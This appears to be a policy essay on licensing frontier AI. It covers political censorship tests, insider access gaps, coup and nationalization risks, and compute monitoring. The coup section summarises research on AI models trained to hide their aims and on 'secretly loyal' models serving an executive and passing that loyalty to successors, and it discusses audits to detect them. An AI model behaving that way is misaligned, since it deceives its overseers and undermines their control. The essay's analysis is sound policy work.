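Remedies for market concentration would do little to reduce political control over what AI models say. If China split its largest AI developers into 20 companies, each would still have to pass the same tests. Reducing it would take a different remedy, such as removing the political categories from the tests or letting an independent body overrule the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).

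China already censored its press, search engines and social media before it regulated chatbots. It made internet companies remove banned content themselves, fined or closed those that didn't, and then extended this arrangement to AI. So although China illustrates how a government can use an approval system to control speech, it is poor evidence that licensing would make a democracy want to do the same. A democratic licensing body would also face independent courts and a free press, and in the United States the First Amendment would limit what it could demand. But officials who did want political tests could add a category to the question bank they already used for safety, without having to build a new system.

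### The American order on ideological bias

The United States has tried to influence the political content of AI models by deciding which ones the government buys. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, which told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma that developers shouldn't build into a model's answers. It also said the government should hesitate to regulate how models work in the private market.

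A company that fails China's tests can't offer its chatbot to the Chinese public, whereas one that ignores the American order loses federal contracts but can still sell to everyone else, so American officials have much less to threaten it with. A government also has a legitimate interest in the accuracy of the tools its staff use. But "neutrality" is nearly as vague as "harming the national image", and the officials who interpret it work for a president who has strong views on the subject.

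The order could still affect what the public sees. Training a frontier model is expensive, and a developer may find it simpler to give all its customers the version that satisfies the government than to maintain two. The pressure to do this would be far greater if the officials who judged a model's neutrality could also delay its release, as American officials did on security grounds in the summer of 2026.

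## The gap between those who hold a model and those who only use it

A developer can sell the public one version of a model and keep a less restricted one for its own staff. Howard argues that licensing would turn this difference into a lasting imbalance of power, and he considers this imbalance the biggest problem that *Frontier AI Regulation* fails to address. His argument would apply even if the licensing body were honest and no company lobbied it.

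### Howard's argument

Howard thinks a general-purpose model will always be able to attempt some harmful tasks, just as any computer that can send letters can also send a blackmail threat. A regulator that demands safety therefore can't let the public have the full model. It can approve only a narrow service built on the model, such as a chatbot that refuses certain requests. This would rule out open-weight models, which anyone can retrain.

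The licensed company's staff keep the full model. They can alter it, study it and use it to build a better one, which then helps them build the next. Outsiders can use only the restricted service, so Howard expects them to fall further behind. As the gap grows, they stand to gain more from obtaining the weights. Some will try theft, bribery or blackmail. Others will seek powerful jobs at the companies or in the government departments that oversee them. Whoever succeeds might use the model to seize more power.

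Howard's starting point is hard to dispute, but regulators don't have to demand a guarantee of safety. They approve cars and medicines they know will kill some people. If they insisted on certainty, they would have to refuse the chatbot too, since people can get past its safeguards, as someone apparently did with Fable 5 in June. The size of the gap therefore depends on how much risk regulators will accept. They may not accept much, because the public will blame them for a disaster but rarely notice a benefit it never received.

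Howard also expects weights to leak, which conflicts somewhat with the rest of his argument, because the licensed companies would lose their exclusive advantage if copies spread widely. Both claims can be true only if hostile governments and criminal gangs get copies while most other people don't. That seems plausible, since a hospital or university is unlikely to run a stolen model.

### What weights allow that a service does not

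A customer of an AI service sends text to the developer's computers and gets text back. The developer decides which model answers, what it refuses and what records to keep. Someone who has the model's weights can run it on their own chips and make those decisions themselves.

The most useful freedom is probably fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples. The researchers who made a Meta model more favourable to Beijing needed only 6,400 examples. The same method can adapt a model to a hospital's paperwork or stop the model from refusing requests. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service, but they choose which models to offer. In July 2023 Howard noted that customers could fine-tune only older commercial models, and that OpenAI would have more than a year's head start by the time it offered fine-tuning for GPT-4.

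Researchers with the weights can also read a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change them to see how the answer changes. This can help explain behaviour that a conversation with the model wouldn't explain. Holding the weights also means that no supplier can take the model away. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 on 12 June, its customers lost access that night, while a company running an open-weight model on its own machines could have carried on.

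Employees also have advantages that don't come from the weights. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that frontier companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which comply with any request. An employee may also be able to rewrite a model's standing instructions, connect it to the company's private code and let it start training runs. A thief who copied only the weights would not get the company's code or chips.

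The gap depends heavily on access to chips. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI stands for recursive self-improvement) quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their models with 10,000 times as much computing as ordinary users do. Publishing the weights would therefore narrow the gap less than Howard suggests, because few people could afford to run a frontier model on that scale.

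Access can also have several levels. The journalist Michelle Hawley reports in *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its Most Powerful Public AI Model Yet* that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, passes some requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, along with some attempts at distillation, the help a competitor would most want. Neither the public nor the approved partners who use Mythos 5 get the weights.

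### How much a delay is worth

If a licence delays a model's release, the developer's staff can go on to better models while the public waits. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, provides a way to estimate the resulting lead. It measures the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. The tasks are mostly in software. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated in November that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. If officials hold a model back for d days, and the developer keeps improving its models and using the new ones meanwhile, its lead over the public is

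lead = 2^(d/110)

The table applies the formula to the 30 days in the June executive order, the 90 days in its earlier draft and the FDA's 180 days. It also shows results for the longer doubling time of 130.8 days that METR (2026) published in January.

| Delay before public release | Lead if task length doubles every 110 days | Lead if it doubles every 130.8 days |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1.2 times | 1.2 times |
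| 90 days | 1.8 times | 1.6 times |
| 180 days | 3.1 times | 2.6 times |

Suppose the best public model can complete a task that takes a person 24 hours. At the faster pace, a 30-day delay would give insiders a model that can complete a 29-hour task, and a 90-day delay would give them one that can complete a 42-hour task.

A lead of 1.8 times doesn't mean 1.8 times as much power. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI progressed from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The doubling time seems more solid. When the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human times in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error of that size would put the 90-day lead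 between about 1.7 and 1.9 times.

It is more doubtful whether METR's tasks resemble ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares projections based on METR's measure with data from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the projected tasks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly than the projections between June and October. A 90-day lead may therefore be worth much less than 1.8 times on everyday work.

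### Whether the lead would grow

If every model reaches the public 90 days late, insiders stay 1.8 times ahead for as long as the pace of progress holds. Howard expects outsiders to fall further behind, which requires the insiders' models to speed up research at the company by more than the public versions speed up everyone else's.

The strongest evidence on this comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on the company's internal data. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, summarises the findings in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's models improved about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, though this estimate is uncertain, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI was probably most of the reason the faster pace continued.

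Cotra then estimates how much AI must be helping the researchers. Models improve through better methods and more computing. If computing grows no faster than before, methods must improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If these count equally, the pace of discovery rises with the square root of the work done, so AI must multiply that work by four to nine. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

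These figures support Howard's feedback loop but also suggest a limit on it. Cotra estimates that multiplying the researchers' work by ten only doubled the pace, since they still needed computing power to test their ideas. The doubling is also relative to Anthropic's own earlier pace, not its competitors' pace. Competitors can use the public models too, so Anthropic gains on them only to the extent that its unreleased models are better.

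That difference may be large, since Mowshowitz points out that the speed-up is clear only when models Anthropic hasn't released are counted. But outsiders can't measure it well. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. If Anthropic is right, its staff have an advantage in knowledge as well as in models.

### The gap without a licence

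Companies already create this gap for their own reasons. Before Altman asked the Senate for licensing, OpenAI had used GPT-4 internally for six months and then released it, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). At the 2026 pace, six months would give a roughly threefold lead. Anthropic seems to have used Opus 4.6 and 4.7 internally before release, and OpenAI seems to have done the same with GPT-5.5.

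The gap can also narrow without a government order. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that Fable 5 came out less than three months after Anthropic had considered such a model too disruptive to release to more than a handful of organisations. The release ended the delay, but the public still couldn't use the model's full abilities in hacking or biology.

Many researchers expect companies to withhold more from the public in future. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that half of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view expected companies to keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and only 20% expected a public release. One predicted that companies would train a powerful model, never release it, and sell cheaper models distilled from it, partly so that rivals couldn't distil the original.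 Other participants described pressures against secrecy, such as the need for revenue, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

Licensing would therefore widen an existing gap, probably most by restricting open-weight models. If these are four months behind the best closed models, the same formula puts them behind by a factor of about 2.2. If a rule stopped all new open releases, then after a year the newest weights anyone could download would be 16 months behind, a factor of about 22. An American licence wouldn't have that effect by itself, because the best open-weight models come from Chinese developers, who could keep publishing them.

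### Rules for internal use and wider access

A waiting period gives insiders no lead if the company must also wait to use the model. Amodei's November outline includes both such a wait and a power to block internal use. Most existing rules are much weaker. Kwon and Casper explain that California and New York require large developers to send officials quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Some duties apply only once a company uses a model "extensively" inside the business, and neither state defines the word.

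A federal bill from 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would go further and forbid companies to deploy a model that doesn't comply. But under the bill, a model is deployed only when someone outside the company gets access, so a developer could use a noncompliant model internally for years without breaking the ban. European law may cover more, because it applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use. A licence for internal use would also be harder to apply than one for release. Staff may retrain a model daily and gradually rely on it more, so there may be no launch date on which an official could step in.

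Legislators could also make wider access a condition of the licence. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) recommends the opposite for the most capable models. It would let anyone use limited models for learning, require registration for stronger ones, and reserve frontier models for vetted organisations and purposes. Howard counters that most people would use full access to create and protect, and that experts around the world would find dangers that a few companies would miss. But even a small number of attackers could do great damage before defenders had repaired their systems, which is the worry that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos.

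### What staged access achieved in 2026

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave selected organisations early access to Mythos, and it provides the best evidence so far on a middle course between secrecy and open release. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) compares the software flaws disclosed by 13 members, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, with those disclosed by Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms barred from using the model. The Chinese firms had their own, weaker AI tools. On one test of the ability to exploit flaws, Mythos scored 57.2 and a leading Chinese model scored 21.4.

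The firms with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the Chinese firms, and disclosed about two and a half times as many high-impact flaws. They took no longer to fix them. Each disclosure gives attackers information, but the extra disclosures don't seem to have helped, since attackers didn't exploit more of the firms' flaws. The share of flaws exploited within a month fell by about two thirds, from 1.4%, but this share falls automatically when firms disclose many more flaws and attackers exploit the same number.

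Outside researchers, who earn rewards by finding flaws in other companies' software, had no access to Mythos. Those who had worked only on the selected firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' code. They were no less active than before, so the selected firms' advantage didn't make the outsiders stop looking for flaws, and other companies may have become safer as a result.

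Anthropic didn't choose the firms at random, and China has stricter disclosure rules, though Mosk found no sign that those rules changed around the launch. Public records don't show how many flaws remain or whether users installed the fixes. Within these limits, the results support giving defenders early access. They also support Howard's claim that people with the best models gain a large advantage over people without them, which in this case happened within a few months. The results can't show whether open release would have been safer, because no comparable group of firms faced attackers who also had Mythos.

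## Why fewer developers could make a coup or nationalization easier

If full access to the best AI models gives people power over everyone else, anyone who wants that power has a reason to take over a company that develops those models. Each frontier developer is therefore a possible point of capture, meaning an organisation that a head of state, a foreign spy or its own chief executive could seize, coerce or infiltrate to gain control of advanced AI. Critics of licensing worry that it would leave few frontier developers, and few rivals able to resist whoever captured one.

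### How AI could make a coup easier

Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight and civil servants to carry out orders, and any of them can refuse. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, argues that advanced AI could remove this restraint and let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy. The report considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons design, political strategy and hacking. It names three risk factors.

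AI that is loyal to a single leader could make a coup easier. If AI systems replaced soldiers and officials, whoever commanded the systems would no longer need many people's consent. A head of state could ask for loyal systems without seeming to plan anything improper, because heads of state are often the formal commanders of the armed forces. In a war or another emergency, a government might also deploy such systems before anyone had agreed which orders they should refuse.

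A model might also be secretly loyal, appearing to serve the army or a ministry while working for someone else, most likely an executive at the company that built it. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims, though in 2025 Davidson and colleagues still considered this deception basic and easy to discover. An executive who tried to create a secretly loyal model then would have needed a lot of technical work from staff, and someone would probably have noticed. If AI systems take over the work of building new models, fewer people will be in a position to notice, and a secretly loyal model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps build.

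The last is exclusive access to the most capable models. Staff already have better models than the public, and a similar gap could develop within a company. A chief executive might demand unmonitored access to a model that most employees can't use, perhaps by saying that monitoring creates legal risks. Senior officials could demand the same on national security grounds.

Davidson and colleagues support these claims with reasoning and hypothetical scenarios, and don't estimate how likely a coup is. Loyal or secretly disloyal AI becomes most dangerous after governments have given it work that soldiers and officials now do. Exclusive access could help someone seize power before then, and it is the risk most closely tied to the number of developers.

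### Why a single project would be the worst case

Davidson and colleagues think the danger is significantly higher if only one project develops frontier AI. Nobody else would know enough to check its models for secret loyalties. The project could check them itself, but the AI systems doing the checking might be disloyal too. If several developers had similar abilities, a government could use one company's models to monitor another's.

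A sole project would also not have to compete for customers, so it would have less reason to share its best models. The government and the army would both depend on it, so any hidden loyalty or security flaw would affect all their AI systems at once.

Having several developers doesn't remove the danger. If AI begins to speed up its own development, one company could pull so far ahead that its rivals no longer restrain it. Ten licensed developers might offer little more protection than one if nine of them were a year behind.

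The report advises governments to avoid centralizing AI development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. Davidson and colleagues accept that a single project might end a dangerous race, spend more on safety and protect its weights better. Forethought has examined this trade-off in more detail elsewhere. If a government does centralize, they would prefer a partnership with private companies to nationalization. They also want several organisations to sell access to the project's models, courts and legislators to oversee it, and no single official to have too much authority.

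Davidson and colleagues expect the number of leading projects to shrink because of rising costs, faster progress and government centralization. They don't list licensing as a cause, although they mention that a leading company might lobby for restrictions on its competitors. They even suggest that regulation could require developers to seek approval before some dangerous projects, so that a company's leaders couldn't act alone. A critic who cites their report against licensing therefore has to show separately that a licence would reduce the number of developers, which depends on its cost, the delay it causes and how officials use their discretion.

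### Counting the points of capture

Capturing every developer is probably harder when there are more of them, but an attacker also has more chances to capture at least one. Suppose each developer independently has a 10% chance of falling under someone's control. With n developers, the chance that at least one falls is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, and the chance that all of them fall is 0.1ⁿ.

| Developers | Chance that at least one falls | Chance that all fall |
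|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 34% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | one in ten billion |

Having fewer developers is safer if capturing one is enough to cause a disaster, for example if a group could use a stolen model to make a biological weapon before anyone could respond. Having more is safer if the other developers can stop the captured one. In an intermediate case, where a group needed to control at least half the developers, its chance of success would be 19% with two developers and about 0.2% with ten.

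Davidson and colleagues think groups could keep each other in check if all of them had powerful AI. The coup they fear is probably closer to the case in which having rivals helps prevent it. But the rivals would need models about as good as the captured one, and they would have to notice the plot in time. Since an AI company can't arrest anyone, they would also need a government or army willing to act on their warning.

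Reducing the number of developers is most dangerous when it removes the last rival. Suppose that losing any developer does some harm, and that losing all of them does additional harm, such as a lasting dictatorship. If a licence requirement reduces the number of developers from four to three, the chance of losing at least one falls by about seven percentage points, while the chance of losing all of them rises by less than a tenth of a point. The requirement would increase the overall danger only if the additional harm were more than 81 times as bad as the first. If the number falls from two to one, the first chance falls by nine points and the second rises by nine, so the additional harm only has to be worse than the first. The arithmetic therefore supports the warning about a single project much better than it supports a general rule that more developers are safer.

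The 10% would also change with the number of developers. A small company may have weaker security than a large one, and a government can guard three companies more closely than 30. But spies who had divided their efforts among ten companies could concentrate on the two that remained. Nobody has measured these effects, so the table is useful only for working out which assumptions matter.

The least realistic assumption is that the developers' risks are independent. A common licensing body links those risks, because someone who controlled it could threaten to revoke every company's licence. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone captures the licensing body and uses it to control all the developers. With ten developers, the chance that all are captured rises from one in ten billion to slightly over 2%. With two, it rises from 1% to about 3%. The chance that at least one of the ten is captured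 rises only from 65% to 66%.

Critics can therefore argue that licensing makes a takeover easier even if it doesn't drive out any company. Licensing more developers would do little to help, because the risk of losing all of them would stay above 2% however many there were. But developers in one country already share a government, and often suppliers of chips and computing. Even without a licensing statute, American officials got both Anthropic and OpenAI to hold back models in June 2026. The 2% should therefore include only the risk that a licensing body adds, which may be small if the government could already coerce every company by other means.

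### How the US government could take control of an AI company

Nationalization means a government takes ownership or operating control of a private company. Unlike a coup, it can be lawful and popular, and a government can later give the company back. An elected government might do it for a good reason, such as protecting model weights from a foreign army. But officials would then control the most capable models, and a later leader who wanted to stay in power illegally wouldn't have to take over a company first.

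The law that comes up most often is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in September 1950, early in the Korean War. CSET's *A DPA for the 21st Century* notes that some people regard it as a way to nationalize industry. The original version came closer to that. It let the president requisition property until 1953, when Congress allowed that power to lapse (Neenan and Nicastro, *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, 2023). Most of the remaining powers need regular renewal, and Congress had renewed them more than 50 times by 2023. The law was still in use in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost U.S. gas* (2026).

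Under the Defense Production Act, the president can still make a company fill government orders first, which officials do regularly. The act also lets the president make a company accept a contract, and allocate materials, services and facilities on whatever conditions he thinks necessary for national defence. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, describes these broader powers as largely untested, though governments used them to ration metals during the Korean War and redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

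On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, which didn't allow the military to use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. The Pentagon had originally accepted those terms, but in January Hegseth ordered that all the department's AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to agree. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that officials also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk.

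Rozenshtein, a law professor, thinks the government's legal position would depend on what it demanded. If it only wanted Claude without the restrictions in the contract, officials could say that they were buying an existing product on new terms, and Anthropic could reply that it sold no such product to anyone. Neither side was certain to win, but the act's broad wording probably favoured the government.

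An order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would have been harder to defend, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The act doesn't clearly let the president make a company produce something it doesn't already make, and by default its regulations let companies reject orders for things they don't supply. Such an order might also raise a free speech problem if courts decided that training a model is a form of expression. It would also come closest to nationalization, since officials would be directing the company's engineers even though its shareholders still owned it.

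Hegseth's threat could have worked without a strong legal case, but it apparently didn't change Anthropic's behaviour. jhallard's *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* recounts that the dispute ended when the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. The number of developers probably affected both sides. According to Rozenshtein, other leading companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. This left Anthropic isolated, but it also meant the Pentagon could buy AI elsewhere. A sole developer would have had more bargaining power, but the government would also have had a much stronger reason to force it to comply.

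LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (2024) lists other powers officials could use to supervise developers, such as export controls, emergency economic powers and conditions on federal funding. It also covers section 606(c) of the Communications Act, an emergency power over radio stations and devices that emit radio waves, but rates it as less promising. The government could use these powers to restrict or pressure an American AI company, but not to take ownership of it.

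To take over a company without its owners' consent, the government would probably need to use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public use. The Fifth Amendment requires it to pay fair compensation. *The Nationalization of AI Labs* calls this the most direct legal route but warns that applying it to AI developers would raise unprecedented difficulties. Having fewer companies to buy wouldn't necessarily lower the total price, because three companies that share the whole market could be worth as much as ten.

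A government can also buy shares from a willing company. In June 2026 President Trump told reporters he was open to partial government ownership of AI companies, which he described as a partnership (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) treats the government's share purchases as a form of nationalization. That label seems too strong for a small stake without special rights, which gives officials less control than an export order that can take a model off the market.

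Klaassen (2026), in *The Invisible Hand Wasn't Meant to Be Held by the State*, reports that the government held stakes in 40 companies by November and considers these bids for control, unlike past bailouts. According to Press (2026), in *Assessing the Legal Bases for the Defense Department's Equity Stakes*, the Pentagon never stated a legal basis for the stakes it took in its suppliers. A company that needs an official's approval to release its next model may find it hard to refuse a government offer to buy its shares, even if nobody mentions the approval.

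### Railways, telephones and steel

American presidents have taken over whole industries before, including two during the First World War and one during the Korean War. These three cases are useful to compare because they involved different numbers of companies, though they are too few for statistical conclusions.

| Takeover | Companies | Legal basis | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railways, December 1917 | Hundreds | A 1916 law on wartime transport | Federal control until March 1920 |
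| Telephones, July 1918 | One dominant company and thousands of small ones | A resolution Congress had just passed | Federal control for a year |
| Steel mills, April 1952 | Dozens, including several large ones | No statute, only the president's claim to inherent powers | The Supreme Court ended it in June |

President Woodrow Wilson took control of the railways eight months after the United States entered the First World War, although they had hundreds of owners. The divided ownership may even have made the takeover more likely, because competing companies had failed to clear a huge backlog of freight bound for the eastern ports. A president who wanted to pool the country's AI chips and researchers could use a similar argument against a market with many developers.

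The telephone industry was more concentrated than railways, with AT&T running most of the long-distance network and a majority of the country's telephones. This probably made the government's takeover easier, since officials could agree on terms with AT&T and leave its managers in place. But the government's authority came from Congress and covered the thousands of small companies too. In 1919 the Supreme Court sided with the government in disputes over the railway and telephone rates it had set.

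President Harry Truman seized most of the country's steel mills on 8 April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Defense Production Act still contained its requisition power, but the government didn't use it because it considered the procedure too slow. On 2 June the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no authority to seize the mills. In 1947 Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize companies in labour disputes. The ruling would probably have been the same if a single company had owned every mill.

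Legal authority therefore explains the outcomes better than the number of companies does. Wilson succeeded against both a scattered industry and a concentrated one because Congress had authorized him, and Truman failed without that authorization. The number of companies could still influence whether Congress grants the authority, but these cases don't show whether it does. A court can protect a company only if the government obeys it, so the steel ruling gives little reason to think courts could stop a leader attempting a coup.

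AI companies may also be harder to run after a takeover than railways were. Train crews could keep working under new management with the same equipment. Much of an AI developer's value lies in skills that its researchers have never written down, and researchers can resign. They can join another developer if the government seizes one of several, but if it seizes the only one, they would have to move abroad or leave the field. Having several developers may therefore discourage a government from nationalizing just one, even if it gives them no legal protection.

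Licensing could make nationalization more or less likely. Officials who already inspect AI companies would find it easier to run one, and they could demand shares or control in return for a licence. But a government that can stop a dangerous model through a licensing body has less need to seize its developer. Without that power, a president facing an emergency might use the broadest law available. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), observes that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for political control and sometimes for government ownership. Licensing might satisfy those calls or encourage them.

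### How a licensing body could prevent secret control

Supporters of licensing can reply that an official with access to a company is more likely to catch a plot than outsiders are. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine models for secret loyalties, ideally with access to the training data, the code and the records of who changed it. They also want security measures that bind even the most senior executives, such as having several people review all code. A company may refuse an outside auditor, and a chief executive who is plotting has the most reason to refuse. A licensing body could make the audit a condition of training or releasing the next model.

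The earlier arithmetic also shows how this benefit compares with the added risk. Suppose there are two developers, and audits halve each one's chance of falling from 10% to 5%. The chance that at least one falls drops from 19% to just under 10%, and the chance that both fall from 1% to 0.25%. If licensing also adds a 2% chance that someone captures the licensing body and both developers with it, those figures become about 12% and 2.2%. Licensing would then reduce the risk of losing at least one developer but more than double the risk of losing both. It would reduce both risks only if the licensing body's own chance of capture were below about 0.75%.

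The audits might also fail. Davidson and colleagues warn that auditors may have weaker AI than the company they are examining, or too little access to its models and data. They recommend giving auditors the latest detection research and the company's most powerful AI research tools. This would help most against a chief executive acting against the government's wishes. If the head of state were behind the plot, an agency that answered to him might never look for it, or might approve the model knowing what it contained. Davidson and colleagues therefore want the audit results to go to legislators from all major parties and independent experts as well as the executive branch.

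## What a government must monitor to enforce a licence

A licensing body can audit the companies that apply to it, but it must also detect developers who never apply. Otherwise honest companies bear the burden of the rules while someone else trains a similar model without following them. Officials would have to find unlicensed training, keep restricted weights from spreading, and deal with developers in other countries. All of this requires watching people, and some critics think that surveillance would give the state more power than the licences would.

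### Finding a training run

A run above 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in New York's RAISE Act, is hard to hide. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that a common data-centre chip can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations a second and that training mostly achieves between 15% and 35% of that. At 35%, finishing the run in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) takes

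10²⁶ ÷ (9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 37,000 chips

Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $160 million. No data-centre operator could overlook a customer that large, so the simplest way to monitor developers is the one Microsoft suggested in 2023, which is to have operators identify their customers and report very large jobs. Officials would then watch a small number of businesses. A developer could avoid being reported by splitting the run among several operators. Officials could respond by asking for reports on smaller jobs, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, thinks most AI computing probably doesn't go to frontier developers. Most of the extra reports would therefore concern companies unconnected to frontier models.

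A developer with its own data centre has no landlord to report it. A register of who owns each AI chip, like the registers governments keep for cars, would help, and would put chip makers, dealers and owners under observation. Its main weakness is smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025 despite American export controls. That is about 12 times as many as the run above would need, though they presumably went to many different buyers. In May 2026 the Senate passed a bill to reward whistleblowers who report such smuggling, according to the Office of Senator Warner (2026).

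Location checks are closer to becoming routine. The Chip Security Act would require exporters of advanced chips to have a way to verify where the chips end up. A House committee approved it a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China (Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026)). By November, negotiators were considering adding it to the annual defence bill. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists three methods in the draft: inspections, statements from companies, and signals from the chips themselves.

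A server at a known place can check a chip's location by sending it a message and timing the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply is weak evidence that the chip is farther away, because the network may be busy. Developers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100 chips (Dorsey, 2026, *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*). The chip industry's trade association called the bill's requirements "potentially infeasible", but a congressman who co-sponsored the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them.

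The Center for AI Safety, which supports the bill, maintains that the signals protect privacy and don't enable government surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law warns that they would create new security weaknesses in the chips. A location by itself reveals little about a data centre's users. The larger worry is probably what officials might add later, since a chip that must answer to a server could also be made to stop when the server tells it to. (Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has proposed a temporary pause of this kind for emergencies.)

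The Chip Security Act would do little to enforce an American licence, because it covers chips sent abroad and a chip's location doesn't show what it is computing. To find that out, officials need to inspect the data centre and its records. Inspection gives them the closest view of a company's secrets and staff, but it is practical only at a limited number of sites. Inspections also have to be unannounced. The blogger Laiba Rehman points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) that the bill asks only for "periodic" audits, which would give a smuggler time to move chips before the auditors arrive.

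### Copied weights and foreign developers

Weights are much harder to track than chips. A model with 72 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 144 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. A licence can require the developer to guard the original, which means monitoring the company's employees and networks. If someone posts a copy, officials can order websites to remove it, but people may already have downloaded it.

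People also need far less hardware to run a model than to train one. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of August 2025, models small enough to run on a home graphics card were at most a year behind the best models. A downloaded model can do harm. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

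An American licence doesn't bind Z.ai, and the United States can't send inspectors to Beijing without an agreement with China. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The United States can try to limit the chips that Chinese developers buy, though the smuggling estimate suggests that some get through, or it can seek an agreement under which China polices its own companies.

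### Why critics expect the monitoring to spread

In 2023 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that enforcement would either fail or become oppressive. A malicious developer won't apply for a licence, so officials have to look for unlicensed training. They can do this by watching large data centres, as long as training a dangerous model requires one. But better chips and algorithms make any given level of ability cheaper to reach each year, so officials have to watch ever smaller customers in more countries. Eventually too many people can afford the training for anyone to police them.

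They argue that a computing threshold only postpones this. Unless every capable developer complied voluntarily, enforcement would take "extraordinary powers" and would gain a few years at most. They cited Falcon, then one of the most capable open models, which needed 384 chips for 60 days. They put the cost at under $1 million, which assumes a rental price near the bottom of the range they give. At the top of the range it would be about $2.3 million, but thousands of organisations could pay either amount. The bigger weakness in the example is that Falcon did not match GPT-4. It showed how cheaply someone could train a good model in 2023, but licensing was meant for the best ones.

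Howard went further and doubted that officials could detect even large training runs by monitoring data centres alone. The graphics chips that train AI also run computer games, and he wrote in 2023 that the world had more computing capacity deployed for games than for AI. Gamers could install a small program and lend their machines to a shared training run, as volunteers did for Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor home computers, and Howard thinks licensing can't work unless it does so. He quotes Yo Shavit, a policy researcher who has studied monitoring through chips, as writing that such policing "would be highly unacceptable on ethical grounds".

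### The cost of leading and the cost of following

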